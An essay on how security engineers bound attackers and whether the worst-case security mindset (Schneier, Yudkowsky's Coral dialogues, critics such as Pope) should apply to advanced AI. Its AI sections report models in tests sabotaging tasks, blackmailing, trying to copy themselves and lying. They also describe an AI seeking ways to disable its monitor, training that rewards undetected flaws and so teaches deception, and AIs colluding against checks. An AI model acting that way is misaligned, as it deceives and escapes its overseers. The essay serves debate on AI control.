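# How security engineers bound attackers, and whether the same compromise is safe for advanced AI

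## What does it mean to bound an attacker?

Security engineers build systems that keep working when someone wants them to fail, including bank ledgers, car keys, patient records and nuclear weapons. They usually simplify the problem by assuming a bounded attacker, one with limited money, time, skill, access and willingness to take risks, and they build defences that hold within those limits. An attacker who exceeds the limits will probably get in, and the engineers usually know this.

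Since at least 2017, writers on AI safety have debated whether the same compromise would be acceptable for advanced AI systems, some of which might one day work against the people who run them. These writers take most of their terms from computer security.

### Accidents and attackers

In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a widely used textbook, Ross Anderson (2020) describes the field as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". All engineers deal with error and mischance, but malice changes what counts as a good defence.

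Suppose a business keeps copies of its files on two disks, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000, and a third disk makes it 1 in a million. But a thief with the administrator's password can delete all three copies in the same minute, so the calculation no longer holds because the failures are not independent. The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Reliability and Security* (2004) relays security researcher Crispin Cowan's general point that redundancy deals with random faults, but flaws that attackers trigger need other protections.

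In his foreword to *Security Engineering*, Bruce Schneier (2001) writes that a reliable program has to run on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong at random, while a secure program has to run on Satan's computer, where an intelligent opponent causes the worst failure at the worst moment and then tries again. Anderson and his colleague Roger Needham coined the phrase "Satan's computer".

Attackers also respond to repairs. Anderson writes that after criminals learned to lure bank customers into typing their passwords into bogus websites, many banks began to text their customers an authentication code. Criminals then went to phone shops, posed as the customers and took over their phone numbers, so that they received the codes. Fifty years of attack records are therefore a poorer guide to next year's attacks than fifty years of storm records are to next year's storms, because attackers can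 read the records too.

### The vocabulary, in one small clinic

Imagine a clinic in the United States with two doctors, a nurse and a receptionist. It keeps its patients' records on a server in a back room, and the staff can log in from home.

The remote-login program has a bug that lets a carefully malformed request through without a password. That bug is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to break the system's rules. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, even ones that somebody might trigger by accident. So if the receptionist resets the password of any caller who sounds like one of the doctors, that habit is also a vulnerability.

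An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. For the login bug, it might be a forty-line script, and for the receptionist, it is speaking confidently on the phone.

The clinic can install a fix if the maker of the login program has published one. If the maker does not yet know about the bug, or has had no time to fix it, the bug is a zero-day, and the clinic has nothing to install. Schneier's *Entries Tagged "Israel"* describes a well-equipped attacker's tool, Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that targeted a particular model of Siemens industrial controller. It used four zero-days, along with older flaws that already had fixes. It spread mainly on USB sticks, which carried it into networks with no normal connection to the outside.

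The receptionist needs none of this to read her neighbour's test results, because she already has a login. An attacker with legitimate access is called an insider. Organisations that handle money have worried about insiders for centuries. Anderson names a bank's own staff as the main threat to its core bookkeeping, and reports that banks dismiss about one percent of their branch staff each year, mostly for petty dishonesty. Hospitals can limit what staff see, for example by letting nurses open only the records of patients their department has treated in the past 90 days. Anderson warns that such rules are harder to implement than they look.

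A threat model is a written statement of what the clinic protects, from which attackers, with what assumed abilities, and what it leaves out. A usable one could be very short:

> We protect the privacy of our records and our ability to treat patients when the server is down. We expect criminals who attack thousands of organisations at once, staff who look at records out of curiosity, and occasionally a patient's angry former partner. We assume that none of them has a zero-day or will spend more than a few days attacking us. We do not try to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

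Residual risk is the danger that remains once the chosen defences are in place. For the clinic, it includes attacks by the intelligence service and by any ordinary criminal gang that, contrary to the third sentence, buys a zero-day.

### Four moves

The clinic now has to decide which attackers to defend against, make their attacks harder, prepare for a breach and accept the remaining risk. American law more or less requires this. *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2003), the federal rule on electronic health records, opens with a seemingly absolute duty to "ensure" that records stay confidential, intact and available. The clauses after it are much more modest, referring to "reasonably anticipated" threats and requiring the clinic to weigh its size, its technical abilities, the cost of each measure and the probability of each risk.

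Engineers choose which attackers to defend against early, because everything else depends on that choice. Anderson's next chapter, *Who Is the Opponent?*, grants that engineers can design some components, especially cryptography, to resist all reasonable adversaries, but says nobody can protect a complex real-world system against every possible threat and still get useful work out of it at a reasonable cost. Schneier's chapter *Adversaries*, in *Secrets and Lies*, classifies attackers by their objectives, access, resources, expertise and tolerance for risk. A criminal will risk prison but would rather not die, while a terrorist may be willing to. The curious receptionist has excellent access and very little tolerance for risk, so an access log that someone actually reads may be enough to stop her, but it would do little about a gang abroad. Even a small clinic has to consider such gangs,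 because extortion gangs target "more or less everyone", according to Woods and Li's *Security Engineering* lectures at the University of Edinburgh.

Making an attack harder shows most clearly what a bound does. Suppose that a randomly chosen four-digit PIN protects each patient's online account. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so a program that makes one guess a second will find the right one in under three hours. If the system locks an account after ten wrong guesses, the attacker's chance falls to 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. The lockout limits the number of guesses without making the PIN any stronger.

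The lock also limits only the guesses per account, not the total across accounts. An attacker who does not care whose records they get can make ten guesses at each of 1,000 accounts, and has about a 63 percent chance of opening at least one. The clinic had assumed, without saying so, that limiting guesses per account was the same as limiting the attacker.

Defenders also consider cost. As of June 2026, the rule treats encryption of stored records as "addressable". This means a clinic may leave out encryption if it judges this unreasonable in its circumstances, writes down why, and adopts an equivalent measure if a reasonable one exists.

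Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the clinic prepares for a breach, a habit that larger organisations have made into a design principle called "assume breach". The rule requires retrievable copies of the data, a procedure for restoring what the clinic loses, and a plan for keeping critical work going in an emergency. British hospitals had a gap in such plans in May 2017, when the malicious program WannaCry infected machines at several of them and they shut down their networks to contain it. Anderson notes that they had backup generators but no backup network. They had to close their emergency departments because X-ray images reached the operating theatre through a server in a distant town.

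Somebody accepts the risk that remains. The rule requires measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate level", which allows some risk to remain. *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* reproduces NIST's term "acceptable risk" and defines it as the level of residual risk that someone has determined to be reasonable for a specific system. Someone therefore has to judge the risk as well as measure it. In the clinic, that is probably one of the two doctors, working from an IT contractor's quote.

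### Mossad or not Mossad

*This World of Ours* (2014), a comic essay by James Mickens for a magazine of the computing association USENIX, reduces all threat models to two cases: "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad". Mickens argues that a good password and a refusal to answer dubious emails will probably protect you from anyone other than Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He says nothing will protect you from Mossad, and imagines its agents replacing a victim's phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone.

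Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, complained that security researchers filled their papers with villains of "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers" while ordinary people still had no good way to make a password they could remember. Focusing on an attacker nobody can stop takes time away from work on attackers whom a defender could stop with little effort. The University of Edinburgh now teaches the same point, with a slide by Woods and Li that reads "Not much works against the intelligence community".

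The joke is too simple as a description of attackers, though, and Mickens's own table has columns for a former partner, organised criminals and Mossad. Mickens recommends a strong password against the former partner, but Woods and Li point out that intimate partners know the answers to password-recovery questions, may have physical access to the phone, and sometimes coerce the victim into handing over the password. The attacker with the smallest budget therefore has some of the best access, which a single scale from harmless to Mossad cannot show.

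Capabilities also spread from stronger attackers to weaker ones. Anderson expects spies' tools to reach criminals "sooner or later", so defenders who have no reason to worry about spies may still face their tools. When Schneier reposted the passage in *Mickens on Security* (2015), several readers made the same objection, and one asked which side of the line applied to the group that had just broken into the dating site Ashley Madison. Woods and Li describe a tier of governments that have little hacking ability and buy it from contractors. These governments have to be discreet because a conspicuous attack reveals the exploit.

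Even the strongest attackers have limits. One of Schneier's readers noted that Osama bin Laden survived for about ten years as the main target of the world's most advanced attacker. Another argued that encryption is meant to make spying on everybody expensive, so that an agency has to choose its targets, and was never meant to save a person the agency has singled out. This second point seems the best correction to the joke. A top-tier state attacker, meaning an intelligence service or military able to spend years and very large sums on one target, can get almost any particular clinic's records, but it cannot get every clinic's, and it has little reason to want this one's. The clinic is safe from Mossad for those reasons, and its own defences contribute nothing to that safety.

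### The dispute over AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that once an organisation gives such a system authorised access to files and networks, it poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, resorted to blackmail, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and lied about what they had done, though Pistillo and colleagues note that behaviour in a contrived test does not necessarily carry over to real use. Official definitions were written with people in mind. The glossary of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), lists individuals, groups, organisations and governments as possible adversaries, and has no entry for software that acts on its own.

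Some critics reject the comparison between security and AI before the question of an attacker's limits arises. Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that security has clear signals of when somebody has broken a system, while alignment research mostly lacks them, so habits that work in security may mislead alignment researchers. Critics also say that training an AI involves no adversary. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* calls this the sceptics' central argument and replies that there is a more basic kind of adversity than a person who wants to do harm. *AI safety mindset* (2017) says this adversity comes from the search itself, because a system smarter than its designers may find ways to reach its objective that they never foresaw. This disagreement is largely about how likely a misaligned AI is. If developers did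 build one, it would search for weaknesses in their controls, and they would need to consider its limits regardless of who was right about training.

Some AI safety writers hold advanced AI to a worst-case standard, under which the system must stay safe whatever an attacker does, without relying on the attacker's limits. They appeal to the security mindset, which *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes as defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions as well as against imagined attacks. Critics answer that almost no security system in use meets this standard. An ordinary clinic and its bank don't meet it, yet both get by, so the critics think the standard caricatures the field it claims to copy. Defenders of the standard reply that the clinic gets by because its attackers are people, who run out of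 money, fear prison, get locked out after ten wrong guesses, and can move on to an easier target. Without those limits, the same defences might be as weak as a four-digit PIN that allows unlimited guesses. Whether ordinary practice discredits the worst-case standard therefore depends on which of these limits a misaligned AI would share.

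## What does the worst-case ideal in AI safety debates ask for?

The people who brought the security mindset into debates about AI asked for something narrower than systems with no route to failure at all. Most of what they asked for goes back to a magazine column by Bruce Schneier and two dialogues that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published in November 2017. Critics who call the worst-case standard a caricature tend to describe it as the broader demand.

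### A tube of live ants

In *The Security Mindset*, an essay first published in *Wired* in March 2008, Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for the address where the company should post them. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. He writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail.

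Schneier also describes a University of Washington course whose students reviewed the security of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealership's service desk by giving only her last name, and realised that a thief could do the same. She then asked whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax. Schneier would also like to know who would be liable and whether insurance would cover the loss. He does not rule out that the dealership is right to change nothing. He wants people to notice and question such weaknesses, but he sets no limit on how many may remain.

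One of his readers didn't always lock his own car, since it had no roof or windows in summer, but he usually took off the front of the radio and locked that up.

### A googol of bad inputs

Yudkowsky's first dialogue is more demanding. Coral, a security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is harder to write than software that merely works. Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, about 8,000 bits, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being a bad one. A computer that had tried a billion random inputs every second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10²⁷ and almost certainly found no bad ones.

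An attacker who understands the program can find a bad input without guessing at random. A googol is about 2³³², so the bad inputs might be all those that match a certain pattern in 7,668 of their bits, with any values in the other 332. Anyone who works out the pattern from the code can write a bad input on the first try. The malformed request that opens the clinic's login program is probably an input of this kind, and the staff could log in every day for decades without sending it by accident.

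Amber concludes that programmers are in a battle of wits with an adversary. Coral says this is almost right, but "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Optimisation here means any process that searches for particular outcomes, whether or not it is hostile to the designer. Coral adds that if a program has no bad inputs, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference, because there is nothing for the search to find. Coral uses this remark to explain what searching does and never says that real programs have no bad inputs, though readers who take the ideal to be zero failure routes may have the remark in mind.

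### Removing an assumption

Coral calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia", and treats it as an easier part of the security mindset than questioning one's own assumptions. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this division is his own, not Schneier's, though he thinks security professionals already practise both parts.

His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer hides the password file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Amber likes this because the attacker now has to steal both the file and the key. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys. An attacker who has read the file and the first hidden key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so more keys would add very little. The clinic's extra file copies had the same weakness against a thief with the administrator's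 password.

Coral would rather not store the passwords. The computer can instead store a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets only hashes, and typing in a hash does not log anybody in, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

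Coral would still try to keep people out of the file, in case the hash function has a secret flaw. Coral would also add a "salt", a random value mixed into each password before hashing, so that a thief has to attack each password separately. Both measures are backups for a main defence that is "supposed to just work and be unassailable".

Hashing is very good but not unassailable, because a thief who has the hashes can test guesses on their own machines, where no lockout applies. A former security consultant who posts as daozaich made this point in a comment under MIRI's dialogue. Security people measure how hard a password is to guess in bits of entropy, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. By daozaich's estimate, 30 bits is often enough while the attacker has to guess through the login page, but once the file is stolen, any password under 45 bits (about 35 trillion possibilities)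 is lost, and anyone under 80 should feel uncomfortable. Hashing therefore replaces the assumption that nobody can read the file with a much safer one, but the new assumption still sets a bound on the attacker, in this case on how many guesses they can make.

### Coral's own threat model

Coral is willing to use such bounds. Near the end of the dialogue, Coral suggests stating the case for a system's safety as plain factual claims, for example that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits is about 1.1 quadrillion possibilities, so an attacker making a trillion guesses would have slightly less than a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular password.

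Coral then asks why anyone should believe in the trillion, and breaks it into smaller claims. The system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these allow about 780 billion guesses. This is a threat model with a bounded attacker, much like the clinic's but with numbers in it. Coral's complaint is about designers who rely on such limits without writing them down or checking that they believe them. (The stolen file shows why the checking matters, because the one-second delay protects only the login page. A machine that tried ten billion guesses a second against the hashes would get through all 1.1 quadrillion in about 31 hours.)

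Coral does not promise success either. The security mindset offers "a chance that your system takes longer than 24 hours to break", and the point of removing an assumption is "not that we are then absolutely secure and safe and can relax".

Yudkowsky's second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), goes further in accepting failure. Coral says that fixing bugs as they turn up is a sensible plan for software that is off the internet, has few users, handles no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone. But Coral thinks the project of a company Amber has invested in is hopeless. The company's drones will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods, and its founder has given little thought to people who might trick the drones into handing over money.

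Coral even asks whether the drones have safeguards of this sort. They could carry only a limited share of the company's cash each day, with enough in reserve to repay every customer, and staff could check paper receipts daily to catch problems early. The drones have none of these safeguards, but Coral would apparently have objected less if the company had capped its losses this way. Securing a novel system also takes longer. Coral's "very optimistic" estimate is that it adds at least two years or 50 percent to development time, whichever is less.

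### The rule for AI

Yudkowsky is much stricter about AI. In an aside in the first dialogue, he recalls someone telling him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself very fast while its programmers were away overnight. He replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked the results. As long as the measuring and suspending work, it doesn't matter whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond. He also wants an AI to wait for permission before using a new capability, so that safety does not depend on an operator being awake and quick enough to stop it.

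Yudkowsky turns this into a general rule that AI systems should never run "a search that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty". For example, an AI might look for a way to switch off its monitor after its developers have blocked every way they can think of. If it finds nothing, they are safe only because it was not clever enough. Yudkowsky would say they should have built a system that never looks for a way to do this.

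This standard assumes the worst about only one thing, the AI's capability. Yudkowsky still relies on other assumptions, such as a working suspension mechanism, but he refuses to rely on the AI being slow or weak. *AI safety mindset* recommends the same attitude to anyone who hopes to control several AIs by setting them against each other. Designers should put themselves in the AIs' position and keep looking for a way to win, instead of "imagining the helpless superintelligences giving up".

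*Security Mindset* (2022) gives the usual reason for accepting a limit on the attacker for passwords but not for AI, which is that companies recover from breaches. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history, and its share price soon recovered. The writer, who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, found scalable ways to eliminate only about 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities, and doubts that more than a few substantial programs could go a year without paying out on a million-dollar reward for finding flaws. The writer takes this as a warning, because people would not recover from a catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are.

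*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) uses spaceflight to make a similar point about having only one attempt. According to Steven Adler's review, the book argues that controlling a superintelligence would be like the hardest space missions, only harder. Engineers can only approximate Mars's atmosphere in tests, and a craft that meets something unexpected there may crash, as the Mars Polar Lander seems to have done, even though nobody was attacking it. Schneier endorsed the book as a sober account of "the very real risks of AI", but he didn't say that AI developers should meet a worst-case standard.

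Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a point about this step. Space probes show why engineers should be strict when they get only one attempt, but they cannot show that AI developers will get only one.

### Tolerated fraud and chosen dragons

A commenter on the second dialogue, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, asked why lax security is a mistake. The commenter argued that thieves probably have most people's card details, yet few people lose more than $1,000, and banks can refund them. Companies could spend much more on prevention, but fraud is a tiny fraction of their costs and would ruin them only if it grew a hundredfold. If the security experts were right, the commenter wrote, the world's financial system should be about to collapse. Another reader was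 less comfortable, because someone who sees many small security holes cannot be sure they will all stay small.

The fraud example is a strong argument against treating every known security hole as an emergency, but a weaker one against Coral, who would allow losses that a company can cap, notice and repay. Banks can do all three with card fraud.

*Extreme Security* objects instead to defending against an attacker whom nobody has reason to expect. It argues that "password" is a bad password because attackers are likely to try it. If some quirk of psychology guaranteed that they never would, it would be the best password. High-frequency traders sometimes leave exploitable bugs in place because a fix would slow them down by a millisecond. In the paper's view, someone who leaves a door unlocked and is not robbed has won, even if by luck.

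One critic argues that people in AI safety debates, unlike security engineers, don't bound the attacker. When someone proposes a tool for reading an AI's goals, an objector says the AI might have modified itself to fool the tool. When someone proposes having two AIs debate each other, the objector says they might secretly make a deal. The objector never has to explain why training would produce such an AI, and the opponent is always "an imaginary Evil Supervillain" whose AI can pass any proposed check. The critic thinks developers have some choice over what kind of AI they face, and wants objectors to say which training method would produce the AI they fear.

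This is a fair complaint about how people argue. It is also useful, because an objection that works against every proposal cannot help anyone choose between them. The author also admits that the alternative is fragile because it depends on guesses about when and how developers will build advanced AI, and would prefer not to risk the world on those guesses.

A reader replied that checks can fail without a supervillain. Suppose developers try many candidate systems and keep those that pass their checks. Aligned systems always pass, and so does one misaligned system in a million. If one candidate in a hundred is aligned, the aligned systems that pass outnumber the misaligned ones by about 10,000 to 1. But if only one in a billion is aligned, the same checks pass about 1,000 misaligned systems for every aligned one. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The reader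 thinks aligned systems are very rare, and the argument depends on that claim.

### Does training create an adversary?

Quintin Pope is much more optimistic about what training produces, and he denies that training resembles an attack. He argues that a security measure that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn to use the ones that work, whereas a training method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time should keep working at that rate. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, does not search for ways around the developers' method. AI systems do face adversaries, but these are users, who for instance write prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules.

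Pope also thinks that intuitions from security mislead people about machine learning. Developers can often double a model's size or swap two neighbouring layers without doing much harm, whereas reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol will usually break it. This shows that neural networks tolerate random changes, but it is weaker evidence that they withstand deliberate attacks, because the program with a googol of bad inputs would tolerate random inputs too.

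Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and that anyone who built one would need the security mindset. He wants to avoid building one, and he thinks that work involves no adversary. In the discussion under his essay, a reader answered that avoiding a misaligned AI also requires the security mindset. Developers choose what to reward and which data to train on, and the reader expects most possible choices to produce an AI with the wrong goals. The reader concluded that, before training an AI to maximise something, developers should ask what they would get if the training succeeded.

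*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* offers an example from biology of a search that goes wrong without an enemy. Michael Wade repeatedly selected populations of beetles for low numbers of adults. Some populations became less fertile, as he might have hoped, but others took longer to develop, and in others the beetles ate more of the eggs and larvae. Wade had selected for small populations, and each of these changes could produce them.

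The same post describes a hypothetical case in which developers train an AI to write software, rewarding it for good performance and penalising it for any security flaw they find. When the AI writes a flaw they cannot detect, they give it the full reward, which trains it to write more such code. The developers have unintentionally begun to teach the AI to deceive them.

In this example, clean code would earn the same reward as code with hidden flaws, so training favours hidden flaws over visible ones but not over clean code. Hidden flaws would spread only if they were easier to produce than clean code or helped the program score better. If neither were true, Pope's 99 percent might hold up well. If either were true, training would push the AI towards the remaining 1 percent, and a more capable AI would get there sooner. Training can therefore find failures without an adversary, but it is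 most likely to find those that the developers reward by mistake.

### Show us the attack

The pseudonymous writer lc objects to warnings made without evidence. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), lc argues that people remember a security researcher's correct warnings and forget the wrong ones, so researchers gain by listing everything that could go wrong. Hackers guard against this with the slogan "POC or GTFO", meaning that anyone who claims to have found a flaw should produce a working proof of concept or get lost.

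lc illustrates this with two invented conversations about fingerd, a network program of the 1980s. In both, a partygoer warns the program's developer that the C programming language makes it easy to overwrite memory by accident. In the first, they only discuss the danger and agree on a defence against an attack that would not have worked anyway. Years later, most of the internet goes down. In the second, the developer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and returns with an attack that works and a defence that would stop it.

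In the second story, the internet still goes down, because somebody invents a different attack. According to lc, the two of them should have changed the language or its compiler so that programs could not corrupt memory at all, and Coral would have given them the same advice. So lc wants people to test their claims about attacks, but does not object to removing assumptions.

Demonstrations have a limit when the feared attacker is a superintelligence. One of lc's readers did not want to see a proof of concept for that, and suggested that people with arguments but no evidence should admit they are unsure. In the discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, a critic complained that researchers had demonstrated almost none of the failures they warned about outside toy systems. Another participant replied that current AI systems might be safe only because they are weak,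 just as it is safe to annoy a kitten but not a tiger. Researchers have since produced some of the demonstrations the critic wanted, including the sabotage and blackmail that Pistillo and colleagues describe, but only in contrived tests and with systems that people could still stop.

### Where the charge of caricature is fair

The charge is fair against the objector in *Extreme Security*, who rejects each proposal by imagining an AI that can defeat it, and against anyone who says that security engineers refuse to release a system until no hole remains. Coral sometimes comes close to this, as in the second dialogue, which has Coral insisting that every part of a secure operating system that an attacker can reach must be robust, along with everything connected to those parts.

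A commenter offered the operating system Qubes as a counterexample. It runs programs in separate compartments, so its designers mainly have to get the dividing layer right. Another replied that Qubes works only because its designers put security first from the start, and that information can still leak between the compartments. Both seem to be right. The designers had to take security as seriously as Coral demands but found a way to avoid making everything robust.

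The charge does not apply to the advice to remove assumptions. Ordinary engineers routinely hash passwords, so they evidently follow that advice when they have a good way to do it. Otherwise, they keep relying on limits.

Yudkowsky's rule that designers should never rely on an AI being too weak to hurt them is harder to judge, because ordinary security has little like it. Security engineers rely on their attackers' weaknesses all the time, as Coral does with the trillion guesses, and even cryptographic proofs usually assume some limit on the attacker's computing power. But Yudkowsky proposes the rule for AI, because he thinks the first serious failure might be the last. To answer him, critics need to show that developers would get another chance, or that a misaligned AI would have limits they could safely rely on.

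## How do engineers decide which attackers to defend against?

Engineers usually work out what to put in a threat model, such as the clinic's four-sentence one, through a procedure called threat modelling. They list what they want to protect, draw a diagram of the system, list the attackers, look for possible attacks, choose defences and write down what they have left out. Suppose an online shop is doing this for the first time.

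### Drawing the shop

The shop's engineers begin with its assets, which include the customer database, the ability to take orders and the record of who has paid. Then they draw a diagram of the system. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) recommends identifying the running programs, the places that hold data, the data flows between them, and the outside people and systems that interact with them.

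The engineers mark each trust boundary on the drawing, a line where data passes between parts of the system that they trust to different degrees. An order crosses one when it travels from a customer's browser, which the customer controls, to the shop's web server. The engineers might also mark boundaries between the web server and the database, between staff laptops and the administrators' control panel, and between the shop and the company that handles its card payments. Someone looking at the drawing may also remember that last year's marketing consultant still has a login.

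Next, engineers list attackers by goal, access and resources. A criminal gang wants customer data to sell and has money but no access. A teenager who wants to knock the site offline for fun has neither. An administrator who expects to lose their job has full access and needs no money.

### Six kinds of threat

Many engineers look for possible attacks using a checklist called STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed in *The threats to our products* that all of Microsoft's product teams use it while designing software. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* pairs each threat with the property that guards against it.

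| Threat | Property at stake | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone or something else | Authentication | A thief logs in with a customer's password |
| Tampering: changing something without permission | Integrity | A buyer changes the price of a television to $1 |
| Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | A customer denies placing an order, and the shop kept no log |
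| Information disclosure: seeing something without permission | Confidentiality | A customer reads other customers' addresses |
| Denial of service: making the system slow or unavailable | Availability | The teenager floods the site with requests |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | Authorisation | A customer turns an ordinary account into an administrator's |

The engineers can check each trust boundary for the six threats, so four boundaries give them 24 questions. Some answers will be dull, but the list makes it harder to forget a whole category. Microsoft used to ask its staff to brainstorm threats and found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure.

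STRIDE helps engineers find what could go wrong, but not who would attack or what resources the attack would take. It produces the same list of threats whether the engineers are worried about a teenager or a foreign intelligence service. Kohnfelder and Garg point out that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link, so engineers also need a way to find that link.

### Pricing the routes

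Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, describes one way to do this. Engineers write the attacker's goal at the top of a page and the ways of achieving it underneath, then break each of those into smaller steps. In his example, the goal is to open a safe. A burglar could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the burglar has to listen to the owner and get the owner to say it aloud.

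The engineers then estimate the cost of each step. If an attacker needs every step, they add the costs together. If the attacker can choose between several routes, they count only the cheapest one. The result is the cost to attack, the least an attacker must spend to succeed.

Suppose a gang wants a copy of the shop's customer database and has three possible routes. (All prices here are illustrative.) It could trick an administrator into typing a password into a fake website, which costs $2,000, and then defeat the second login factor, a code sent to the administrator's phone, for another $8,000. It could bribe an administrator for $40,000, or buy an exploit for the shop's software for $60,000. The first route needs both steps, so it costs $10,000. It is the cheapest of the three, so the cost to attack is $10,000.

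The shop then gives its administrators hardware login keys, small devices that don't work with fake websites. This raises the cost of the first route by $60,000, but the cost to attack rises by only $30,000, because the gang can bribe someone instead.

| Route | At first | With hardware keys | After exploits become cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a password and defeat the second factor | $10,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
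| Bribe an administrator | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Buy an exploit | $60,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| **Cost to attack** | **$10,000** | **$40,000** | **$5,000** |

In the last column, the price of an exploit has fallen to $5,000, perhaps because AI has made flaws cheaper to find. The shop's defences have not changed, but an attack now costs half as much as before the shop bought the keys. Schneier notes that the values in a tree change over time, so engineers who rely on one need to keep checking the prices.

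Each figure also depends on the attacker. The unhappy administrator can copy the database for nothing. Schneier observes that bored graduate students don't usually bribe people, so with hardware keys in place and exploits still expensive, their cheapest route into the shop costs $60,000. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* adds that prices like these are based on an attacker who hires other people to do the work. For a skilled attacker, the time each step takes may be a more useful estimate.

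Even when all the prices are right, the total is only an upper limit on the real cost of an attack, because there may be a cheaper route that nobody thought of. Schneier therefore suggests asking someone else to add to the tree, over several months if necessary. This should help, but the engineers will still not know how many routes they have missed.

An attack tree is more reliable for showing where extra defences would be wasted. Schneier drew one for PGP, a program that encrypts email. Its users worried about whether their encryption keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but an attacker would find it much easier to record what they typed. Schneier argued that a longer key helps only if the attacker tries to break the encryption.

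### Writing down what is left out

The shop's engineers now have to say which attacks they will not try to stop. Kohnfelder and Garg accepted that some denial-of-service attacks are very hard to prevent and that it is often reasonable not to defend against them, but they wanted each team to identify these cases and give its reasons. They also wrote that there was "very little we can do" to protect a system from an administrator who turns against the organisation.

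The *Chrome Security FAQ*, published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, lists attacks that Chrome's engineers exclude from their security work. They do not try to stop an attacker who can log in to your computer as you, because that person can alter the browser itself. They recommend that you encrypt the disk and lock the screen. They also exclude denial of service, which they treat as a stability or abuse problem.

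Engineers may exclude an attack because it is unlikely, because another team handles it, or because nothing they could build would stop it. An attack excluded for the last reason may be both likely and disastrous. Engineers exclude rogue administrators for this reason, and would probably exclude a misaligned AI with an administrator's access for the same reason. If an organisation gives an AI that access, its software suppliers' decision to exclude this attacker is therefore no evidence that the risk is low.

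An exclusion can also depend on how much of the system the engineers control. If an employee gets around the restrictions a company has set in Chrome, Chromium's engineers generally don't count this as a security bug. They may count it on ChromeOS, where the browser is more closely tied to the operating system, because they can offer stronger guarantees there.

Engineers also change the list of attackers they defend against. Until August 2019, Chrome's threat model left out fingerprinting, in which websites recognise a browser by its peculiarities even if it stores no identifying file. Chrome's engineers then added it as a privacy problem, but warned that they did not expect to solve it soon. *Understanding Google's Post-Spectre threat model*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes how they had to rethink other assumptions after researchers discovered Spectre, a family of processor flaws.

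### Fifteen minutes with a drill

The shop's engineers had to guess the prices in their attack tree, but safe makers can get better evidence by hiring people to break into a safe and timing them.

UL, an American testing organisation, rates safes by how long they resist specified tools. A TL-15 safe must keep testers out for 15 minutes while they use hand tools, picking tools, portable electric tools, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure. A TL-30 safe must last 30 minutes, and the testers may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, the testers succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches through the door or front face. The time is measured as "net working time", which excludes pauses in the attack. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says that two testers work on each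 safe.

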